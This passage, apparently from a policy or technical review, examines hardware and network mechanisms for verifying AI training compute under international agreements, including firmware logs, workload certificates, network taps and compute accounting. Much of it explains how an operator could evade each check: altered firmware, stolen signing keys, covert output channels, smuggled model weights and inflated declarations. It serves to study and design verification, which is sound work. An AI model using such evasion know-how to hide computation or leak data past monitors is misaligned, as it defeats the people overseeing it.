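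Ideally, the chips would report their hashes remotely. Shavit doubts this would be enough against a well-resourced operator, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide, so he proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They would confirm each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.

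The size of the sample depends on how many chips contain evidence. If q is the share of chips that do, and p is the probability with which the verifier wants to find at least one, the number of chips to inspect is about

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

In Shavit's examples, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. Over 48 hours, each accelerator therefore has a 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%, chance of saving at least one, so about 93 of the 512 would contain a hash from the hidden run, or 1.1% of the cluster's 8,192 accelerators. The verifier would have to inspect about 202 accelerators for a 90% chance of finding one of these. If each chip averaged one snapshot a day, inspecting about 42 would be enough, but each snapshot may delay the whole training run.

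If the operator instead disabled the logger by damaging all 512 chips, 6.25% of the cluster would show signs of tampering. Inspectors would then have the same 90% chance of detecting it by checking about 36 chips, so physical tampering would be riskier for the operator.

Sampling chips worldwide is practical only for runs much larger than the hidden one. Shavit estimated that finding any run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days, among 10 million chips, would require 232,000 inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The hidden run is more than 100 times smaller than the runs in that estimate.

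Shavit also describes several gaps in coverage:

- The firmware has to find the weights in memory. The operator could declare where they are, and the firmware could save a copy of the program so that the verifier can check the declaration later. More intrusively, the firmware could run only programs that a trusted server had approved in advance.
- Accelerators also do other work, such as climate modelling, and there is no simple way to tell whether a job is training. Until there is, some chips have to be exempt, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the operator agrees to have monitored.
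- Many accelerators already in use lack the necessary security features.

The exemption is the most serious of these problems for complete mediation, because an operator that may exempt a sixteenth of its cluster can do the hidden run on that part.

### Secure boot and workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose a fuller record called a hardware-backed workload certificate, a signed account of the code, data and model used in a particular job. It depends on secure boot, which prevents a machine from running anything without an approved signature, whereas measured boot only records what the machine has loaded.

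*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes how chips usually verify firmware. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key and puts the matching public key in the chip's read-only memory. Each time the chip starts, it checks the signature and doesn't load the firmware if the signature is wrong. The public key isn't secret, so the chip only has to prevent anyone from overwriting it. Attestation is harder to protect because it also depends on a private key inside the chip that must stay secret.

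With secure boot in place, Baker and colleagues would have the system software, meaning the firmware and operating system, enforce a procedure. For the hidden run it would go like this:

1. When the operator loads the job, it declares that the job is training and states where the model and the training data will be in memory. The code needs no separate declaration, because the operator has to load it anyway.
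2. The system software checks the declaration against the code and the data. For example, accelerators regularly exchange results about the model during training, so the memory declared as the model should be involved in those exchanges.
3. The system software checks that the job follows the rules, for instance by confirming the result of a safety test.
4. The chip signs a certificate with the outcome and adds one to a counter in protected storage.
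5. The verifier collects the certificates and asks the chip for a signed statement of the counter's value. The request includes a new random number, as in measured boot.

The system software can also postpone checking the declaration and the rules. It then logs the relevant data and signs the log. The verifier tests the log later in a confidential environment that releases little more than a pass or a fail.

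The counter lets a verifier detect omitted records, which application logs could not do. In Kamimura's draft, the operator's own software numbers the records, so it can leave one out and give its number to the next. Here, the chip keeps the count in storage that only the approved system software can change. That storage could use tiny fuses, for example, which nobody can restore once they have burned. If each of the 512 accelerators had a count of 301 and the operator handed over certificates for only 300 jobs, the verifier would know that one certificate was missing for each accelerator.

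Baker and colleagues suggest other ways to expose missing certificates. The verifier could use a form of compute accounting, comparing the certificates with the total work the cluster could have done. Or the chips could limit their own performance until they received confirmation that a certificate had arrived. This is the strongest option for a log because unrecorded work would soon become impractical, but it would allow whoever sends the confirmations to slow down the operator's machines. They suggest that a few of the operator's own chips could send the confirmations while the verifier watches, so that the verifier gets the information without the power to interfere.

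The counter doesn't protect against a false declaration. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could hide a forbidden model inside harmless-looking output, or generate training data inside the cluster so that it never appears as input. Checking a declaration against such disguises is the research problem they list as unsolved. Open-source software already exists for a simpler scheme that uses signed certificates but makes much less ambitious checks.

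The example rule depends on which agent launched the job. Even a perfect certificate could identify the model, the data and the code, but not that agent. The operator could name the agent in its declaration, but no chip could confirm it.

### Chips and software outside the procedure

Complete mediation would fail if an operator added accelerators without the certificate procedure to a cluster whose other accelerators have it, because the added chips could exchange data without logging it. It would also fail if an unprotected main processor gave unrecorded instructions to a protected accelerator.

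Baker and colleagues propose that protected chips work only with other chips that present a certificate signed by the verifier. Alternatively, the main processor could list the identities of all chips in the cluster, so that the certificate would show whether any were unexpected or missing. Encrypted connections or repeated challenges could prevent the operator from swapping chips afterwards.

This would probably work for mixed clusters, since a protected chip can refuse to work with unprotected ones. But like attestation of confidential guests, it does nothing about machines outside the scheme, such as 512 older accelerators in another building. The verifier therefore needs a reliable inventory of accelerators, which firmware cannot provide.

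Many chips also let their owner disable secure boot. This is convenient for development, but here it is a failure of tamper resistance because the operator can then load system software that never creates a certificate or advances the counter.

As with hypervisors, a firmware update could remove the option, but according to Baker and colleagues, hardware companies' past attempts at this had exploitable flaws. The hardware counter proposed for hypervisors, which advances while unapproved software runs, would at least provide evidence of tampering. That may be enough if the agreement treats any time spent running unapproved software as a violation.

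Old firmware can also let a chip run without logging. If the supplier has ever signed a version without a logger, secure boot will still accept it, so Shavit proposes hardware that refuses to go back to earlier versions. The operator could also delay the update until just before an inspection, so he suggests that chips attest to it well in advance. Both measures are fairly standard, and old firmware seems the easiest of the obstacles to overcome.

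### Firmware that attests to itself

As with measured boot, firmware attestation is circular, because malicious firmware can report the approved hash for itself. Baker and colleagues compare this to a compiler, a program that translates source code, that has been altered to hide its own alterations, so that inspecting the published source would not reveal them. This is a verifiability problem, because the verifier might have read every line of the approved firmware and still not know whether the chip was running it.

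The proposed answer is again to take chips apart. Engineers remove a chip's layers one at a time and scan each with an electron microscope, a method the semiconductor industry already uses to investigate faults. This is slow because an advanced chip can have up to 100 layers and features a few nanometres wide. A laboratory could speed it up by working on different layers of several identical chips at once.

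The method destroys the chips, so it only works on samples. If the operator had altered the firmware in the 512 accelerators, the verifier would again need about 36 randomly chosen chips for a 90% chance of including an altered one. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, the chips would cost about $1.1 million before laboratory costs. This is affordable for a major agreement, but a verifier could not do it every week. The operator could also avoid detection by restoring the original firmware before the inspection, unless the altered code was in memory that nobody can rewrite.

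Attestation is still useful despite the circularity. Baker and colleagues expect it to detect less sophisticated alterations, and an operator may find it hard to make more sophisticated ones without the supplier's help. The first code to run is usually in read-only memory, so a site operator could change it only by altering or replacing the chip.

### Keys held by the supplier

In an ordinary secure boot, the chip accepts any firmware that the supplier has signed. The supplier could sign a version that doesn't log certain jobs, and someone who stole its signing key could do the same. The chip would accept either version because the signature would be genuine. This threatens tamper resistance, since whoever has the signing key can replace the logger.

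Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the supplier's key and giving the verifier the authority to approve firmware. Revocation is common in cryptographic systems, but the operator is unlikely to welcome this use of it, since the verifier could then approve firmware that spied on the operator or stopped its machines. A chip could instead require signatures from both the verifier and the operator. Either could then block a harmful update, but either could also delay an urgent security fix, which the supplier would still have to write.

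Revocation also depends on circuits that the supplier designed. A dishonest supplier could leave a secret second key in the chip. It could also keep copies of the chips' private attestation keys and sign false certificates without touching the machines. Shavit acknowledges that possible collusion between the chipmaker and the operator adds difficulties, particularly when the operator is a powerful state, but he doesn't offer a solution.

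### Small code, closed source and permanent memory

Firmware might seem the best candidate for Anderson's third requirement, because the code that starts a chip does only a few things and can be much smaller than a kernel. Ruiloba Portilla advises keeping the root of trust, the part that everything else relies on but cannot check, as small and simple as possible.

Most of this code is closed, so outsiders can't read it. It also sometimes does more than its name suggests. Baker and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's GPUs have a broader "GPU System Processor" rather than a separate region only for security functions. A processor with more jobs has more code for a verifier to examine, and the workload certificates would add to that code. The certificates also need a trustworthy operating system on the main processors, so their trusted computing base is much larger than the firmware.

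The smallest and most protected code is in the boot memory, which the chipmaker fixes during manufacture. This prevents an operator from changing the code with software, but it also prevents anyone from correcting a mistake. Researchers have found a permanent flaw of this kind in Apple's boot memory. If a verifier found one in the accelerators, the parties would have to replace the chips or stop relying on them. Replacing 4 million H100s, about as many data-centre GPUs as NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at the same $30,000 each.

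Flaws are common enough that being able to correct them matters. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip with a high security certification. The firmware flaws among these could usually be corrected, unlike flaws in the hardware or boot memory.

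With an open root of trust, anyone can inspect the code and circuits before production, and two parties that distrust each other could agree on a version. The two best-known designs are OpenTitan, which began as a design for a separate security chip, and Caliptra, a block that chip designers can build into a larger processor. A published design doesn't prove what is in a finished chip, though. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier would have to confirm that the root of trust controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy beside a second, hidden one.

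Adoption for verification had made little progress by 2026. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed developing thoroughly vetted open designs, and adopting them in leading AI chips, as work to be done. In April 2026, Ansari mentioned OpenTitan and Caliptra as recommended designs for a future processor that would monitor an AI chip. An accelerator containing one of these designs would have a sound way to check and sign software, but somebody would still have to write the logger.

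The existing features are also inconsistent. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, says that main processors, GPUs and network chips can already prove their identity and show that they have the latest security updates. But he describes these functions as a patchwork without common standards, and thinks an agreement could not really require them until precise standards exist.

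### Site operators and supplier-backed operators

The credibility of a log kept in firmware depends mainly on the supplier's honesty. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, separates threats by the stage at which they usually arise. Side-channel analysis, which extracts secrets from signs such as a chip's power use, is more common once a chip is in use, while hardware Trojans, malicious changes to a chip's circuits, are more common during design and manufacture. The site operator controls the chip while it is in use, and an operator backed by the supplier also has influence over design and manufacture.

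If the adversary is the site operator, the verifier can assume that the chips left the factory as designed, with their signing keys still secret. The operator then has to tamper with enough finished chips for the hidden run. Random inspections and packaging that shows signs of opening give the verifier a good chance of finding a chip that was tampered with. Tamper evidence therefore seems achievable, even though tamper resistance is not.

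An operator may, however, be able to extract a private key through a side channel without visible damage, then use it to sign false certificates that an inspection would not expose. Scher and Thiergart (2024) also warn, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and Baker and colleagues consider the current and next generations unlikely to be robust.

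A supplier that backs an operator could build a counter that ignores certain jobs, or sign firmware that does, so the operator wouldn't need to tamper with finished chips. Every chip would match its official description, and inspecting it for damage would not show whether the logger records every job.

The verifier would then have to examine the design and the manufacturing as well. *COVERT* (2026) notes that existing methods for detecting hardware Trojans need a clean design for comparison, access to the chip's internal design, or design changes that make checking easier. It adds that buyers of off-the-shelf chips have none of these. One earlier method groups chips by power use to find suspicious ones, and needs no clean example. That method would presumably miss a Trojan that the supplier had put in every chip.

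An agreement could require the supplier to disclose its designs. Baker and colleagues describe how the verifier could scan sample chips, compare them with the disclosed layout, and then search the design for hidden functions. They list automating the comparison between chip and design as an open research problem.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviews countermeasures across design and manufacture and concludes that no single technique is sufficient protection. It recommends combining several methods, applying the strictest checks to the chips whose failure would do the most harm, and having neutral third parties carry them out. AI accelerators would be obvious candidates for the strictest checks. But this approach would require chipmakers to open their designs and factories to outsiders, and it would cover only chips made after the checks began.

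Whether an operator has its chip supplier's help may depend on where the chips come from. An operator that buys accelerators from a company in the verifier's country probably won't have that help, although it may worry that the supplier is helping the verifier. If the operator and the supplier answer to the same government, the verifier has little reason to trust a log that depends on the supplier's circuits, firmware and keys.

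## Checks from outside the server: network taps and compute accounting

A logger on the operator's machines always depends on some part of those machines, whether the kernel, the processor's keys or the accelerator's firmware. A verifier can avoid this dependence by putting its equipment outside the servers. That equipment can record the data that enters and leaves a cluster and measure how much computing the cluster did, but it cannot record how a job ran.

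### The Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a Secure Gateway Device that would sit on every network link between a cluster and the outside world. The verifier doesn't have to trust anything inside the cluster. A gateway at the edge of the data centre usually decrypts traffic from the internet, so the device goes just behind that gateway, where the data is unencrypted. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the data centre, the device hashes the encrypted version and the operator has to keep the keys.

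When a server in the cluster sends out a file, the process would go like this:

1. The device overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender can choose freely, such as some port numbers. It then sends the packets on at fixed times. Otherwise the operator could hide a message in those choices or in the gaps between packets.
2. A processor that the verifier supplies calculates one hash for the contents of a group of packets.
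3. The hash goes to the verifier over a separate optical fibre, and the operator stores the data itself.
4. At some later time, the verifier picks a hash at random and challenges the operator to produce the data behind it.
5. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, with a record of the job that supposedly produced it.
6. The facility reruns the job and checks that it gives the same data and the same hash.

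The verifier receives only hashes, but it might still guess the data that was hashed. If each hash covered a single token (the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step), the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and find the one that matches. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent this.

Storing all the data seems affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs serving chatbot users at full speed would send out at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

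The device does not exist yet. A Python simulation handled 39 megabits per second, about 2,500 times too slow for a typical data centre link. But other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at full speed, and the remaining parts are commercially available.

### Optical splitters in place of a trusted chip

Neither side would trust a hash processor made by the other, because the verifier's might leak the operator's secrets and the operator's might produce false hashes. The design uses passive optical splitters, which divide the light from one fibre between two, so that each side can use its own chips and check the other's.

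A splitter on the verifier's fibre gives the operator a copy of every hash the verifier's processor sends. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own data and would notice if the processor had sent anything else. The processor could still hide a message in the timing of the hashes, so a device belonging to the operator forwards them on a regular schedule. Another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded hashes to the processor, which can detect any that the operator has changed.

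The random numbers for the packet headers need similar care, because whoever chose them could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before learning the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, a and b, and the device uses

r = a ⊕ b.

If either number is random, r is too.

A splitter has no software or circuits in which to hide a function. The simplest kind is made of fibres with their glass cores fused together, and inspectors can check it under a microscope. Examining a chip is much harder, and Ilhan and colleagues found no single method sufficient for it.

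### How many challenges are enough

The verifier doesn't need to challenge every hash. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k records at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this gives 96%. The result doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a larger cluster doesn't need more challenges.

However, the chance of finding hidden output depends on its size. At the traffic rate Cankaya and colleagues assume, the example cluster of 8,192 accelerators would send out about 2 petabytes a week. A hidden 1-terabyte model would be 0.05% of that, and 3,200 challenges would have an 80% chance of finding part of it. For a 1-gigabyte file, the chance falls to about 0.2%. A cluster used mainly for training would send out much less data, so the same file would be easier to find.

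### What crosses the boundary

The device applies Anderson's principle of complete mediation to every crossing of the cluster's boundary rather than to every computation. The 512 accelerators in the hidden run can exchange data for 48 hours without creating a hash, because none of that traffic leaves the cluster. The design doesn't prevent or record the run, but it should record any results that leave the cluster.

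This is a strong constraint on an operator that wants to take a trained model elsewhere. It also makes it risky to serve the hidden model from the same cluster, because rerunning the declared model would not reproduce its answers. But many experiments have small results, and Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that some hidden channels would remain. Their estimates are for 200,000 GPUs serving a model at full capacity, and can be scaled down to the example:

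| Hidden channel | 200,000 GPUs | 8,192 accelerators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small variations in a model's answers | 40 megabits per second | 1.6 megabits per second |
| Faked hardware failures that cut answers short | About 1,000 bits per day | About 50 bits per day |

At 1.6 megabits per second, a 1-terabyte model would take about 57 days to leave the cluster. But the operator in the example wants to know whether removing duplicate documents improves mathematics scores, and 50 bits are enough to report the answer and the size of the improvement. If research agents inside the cluster use the result to plan their next experiment, nothing has to leave until much later.

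More exact reruns would narrow the larger channel. A model's answers can vary slightly because accelerators round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. If the operator logs enough detail about the software and about which requests it processed together, the facility can reproduce an answer exactly, leaving no room for a hidden message. The design does not limit hidden messages into the cluster, so an operator could still send instructions disguised as ordinary prompts.

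A network tap's records are harder to tamper with than any log on the operator's machines. The verifier holds the hashes, so the operator cannot alter or delete an old record, and any record the operator cannot explain counts against it. The operator's best chance of evading the tap is to interfere with the device or run a cable around it.

### Physical monitoring of the site

The device is in the operator's building, so somebody has to make sure that it stays connected and that no other link exists. Cankaya and colleagues leave this task out of their design. A wider proposal by Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what it would involve:

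| Level of checking | What it applies to |
| --- | --- |
| Continuous monitoring | People who enter or leave, and the devices they handle; suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers; the cables of the verifier's equipment; the outside perimeter |
| Occasional inspection of random samples | Splitters and other optical parts; the sensors; who made each device; any seals |
| No trust, even after inspection | Chips made outside the relying party's own country; software that it neither wrote nor can formally verify |

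The two sides don't need a processor they both trust, but the guards, cameras and sensors all become part of the trusted computing base. If a guard takes a bribe or inspectors miss a cable, the record can be incomplete even though every hash is correct. In effect, the verifier has to secure a building instead of examining chips, and armies and nuclear inspectors have much more experience with securing buildings.

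The building does not have to be perfectly sealed. Cankaya thinks that keeping radio, power-line and similar leaks below a few kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak out, though a short research result would still take less than a second.

### Cankaya's wider system and the objections to it

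Cankaya uses the same network taps and adds a way to examine the data without removing it from the operator's data centre. At least three small clusters rerun each challenged job. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the third. Splitters give every cluster the same inputs, and no result leaves the room unless their outputs match.

Each party also protects itself against its own fast chips, which are too complex to verify. A small, simple device keeps the operator's claimed result and gives the fast chip only the inputs. A compromised chip can't fake a match without access to that result, so it has to do the calculation correctly.

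The taps could also go deeper into the cluster. Cankaya suggests boundaries around groups of a few hundred accelerators in clusters that serve finished models. If each group in the example had 256, the hidden run would need at least two groups, and its internal traffic would have to cross a tap. This would restore some of the mediation lost with a single outer boundary. But training needs very fast links between accelerators. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on a 100-gigabyte-per-second link would fill a 1-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, so the tap would have to record random samples. They also consider it an unsolved problem to show from such data that a cluster ran only the declared job.

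A verifier can also fill a server's memory with random data and demand random pieces of it at short notice. If the answers are correct and fast enough, the server has no room for a hidden model at that moment. The servers have to stop work while their memory is filled, which takes tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. Experiments with this method are at an early stage.

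Cankaya expects an operator to cheat only in secret, and therefore to be deterred if

probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

Faults weaken this deterrent because a mismatch in a rerun might come from cheating, a software error or a random change to one bit of memory. Mismatches are therefore as hard to penalise fairly as gaps in a log. The draft calls for an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches but does not supply one.

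A reader of the draft objected to its claim that the two sides need no mutually trusted chips. The reader argued that they would at least need a trusted way to track chips, because a government and its companies could build a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya accepted the point but treats it as a separate, mostly political problem. The scale of the problem depends partly on whether developers can split a training run across several small sites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, cautiously assumes that they can, so inspectors would have to find small data centres as well as large ones.

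Cankaya also lists as open questions how to power the taps securely and how much of a cluster's outgoing traffic a rerun can explain, since much of that traffic has nothing to do with training or serving models.

### Compute accounting

A network tap can miss a run whose results are small, and the verifier can't prove that any logger on the servers caught every event. Compute accounting can substitute for that proof. The verifier measures the cluster's total work independently of the logs, then checks whether the declared jobs add up to nearly the same amount. Any hidden work leaves a gap between the totals, so the verifier doesn't have to find the hidden run itself.

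Network taps and compute accounting complement each other. Cankaya and colleagues argue that if enough challenged records pass, an operator would not have had the time and free accelerators to do hidden work as well. This is true only if the declared jobs kept the cluster busy, which compute accounting would establish.

Accelerator-hours are the simplest unit for measuring compute, and cloud companies already use them for billing. Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on the power supply to each server, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. A few meters for the whole building would be cheaper, but the verifier would then have to subtract the electricity used for cooling and other equipment, which adds error.

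If all the accelerators in the example are busy for a week, the total is

8,192 × 168 = 1,376,256 accelerator-hours.

The hidden run's 24,576 accelerator-hours are about 1.8% of that. To notice the gap, the verifier must know the difference between the measured total and the declared work to better than 1.8%. If the agreement allowed a 5% gap for errors, the operator could hide almost three such runs every week.

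The required precision depends on the period and the group of machines:

| Machines and period | Total accelerator-hours | Share used by the hidden run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole cluster, four weeks | 5,505,024 | 0.4% |
| Whole cluster, one week | 1,376,256 | 1.8% |
| Whole cluster, the 48 hours of the run | 393,216 | 6.25% |
| The 64 servers, the same 48 hours | 24,576 | 100% |

Even a crude meter on each server would therefore contradict a claim that the 64 servers were under repair, as the management controllers' power readings would. The operator needs a better explanation for those hours, such as a permitted job that supposedly ran on them.

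### The precision of the declared total

To test that explanation, the verifier has to know how many hours the declared jobs really needed. This is the less precise half of the comparison, because an accelerator's useful output can range from below 1% to around 90% of its theoretical maximum. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to make the comparison:

| Method | Measured total | Amount that the declared jobs explain |
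| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume that jobs ran efficiently | Active accelerator-hours | Declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per hour × utilization) |
| Estimate operations from electricity use | Operations performed | Declared operations × an allowance for repeated calculations |
| Match physical patterns | Active accelerator-hours | Hours in which power use or data traffic fits a declared job |

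In the first method, utilization is the share of the maximum that goes into useful calculations. Suppose the verifier assumes 44%, but the operator reaches 45% by improving its software. The declared jobs then appear to need 2.3% more hours than they did, enough to account for the hidden run. If the verifier instead assumes 45% and an honest operator reaches only 44%, about 2.2% of the hours are unexplained, which looks worse than the hidden run. Baker and colleagues recommend choosing a high figure and helping honest operators reach it.

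The second method estimates the number of operations as

N = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt,

where P is the power used and E the number of operations per unit of energy. The meter gives P, but E depends on the type of calculation, the temperature, the chip's clock speed and its wear. Many training programs also repeat some calculations to save memory, so the verifier has to set a limit on how much repetition it will accept.

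Ordinary variation can be as large as the hidden run. The training speed of Meta's Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues expect significant errors to remain even with better models of how jobs use the hardware, and they think methods outside the chip best suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work. Meters can probably count active hours precisely enough for the example, but it is unclear whether a verifier could estimate the declared work to within 1.8% against a hostile operator.

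### Inflated declarations

An operator can also exaggerate its declared work on purpose. In the example, the permitted jobs use 1,351,680 accelerator-hours, so the operator would have to overstate them by about 1.8%, or 26 minutes for every 24 hours of work. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this, with possible countermeasures:

- The operator can claim to have run the same job, or nearly the same job, more often than it did. The verifier can look for duplicates and set a limit on them.
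- It can declare that a finished model produced certain answers when a cheaper method predicted them. The verifier can demand intermediate results from inside the model, which are harder to predict.
- It can submit code with calculations that have no effect on the result, and skip them in the real run. The verifier can search the code for unnecessary work, but this looks like the hardest of the three to detect.

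Rerunning random parts of a job would not expose the unnecessary calculations, because the submitted code gives the correct answer whether or not the original run included them. Physical patterns might help, since a job that skipped these calculations should finish sooner or use less power than the submitted code would. But the operator could fill the difference with hidden work, and Baker and colleagues warn that the operator might compress a job into fewer hours while keeping the job's usual physical pattern.
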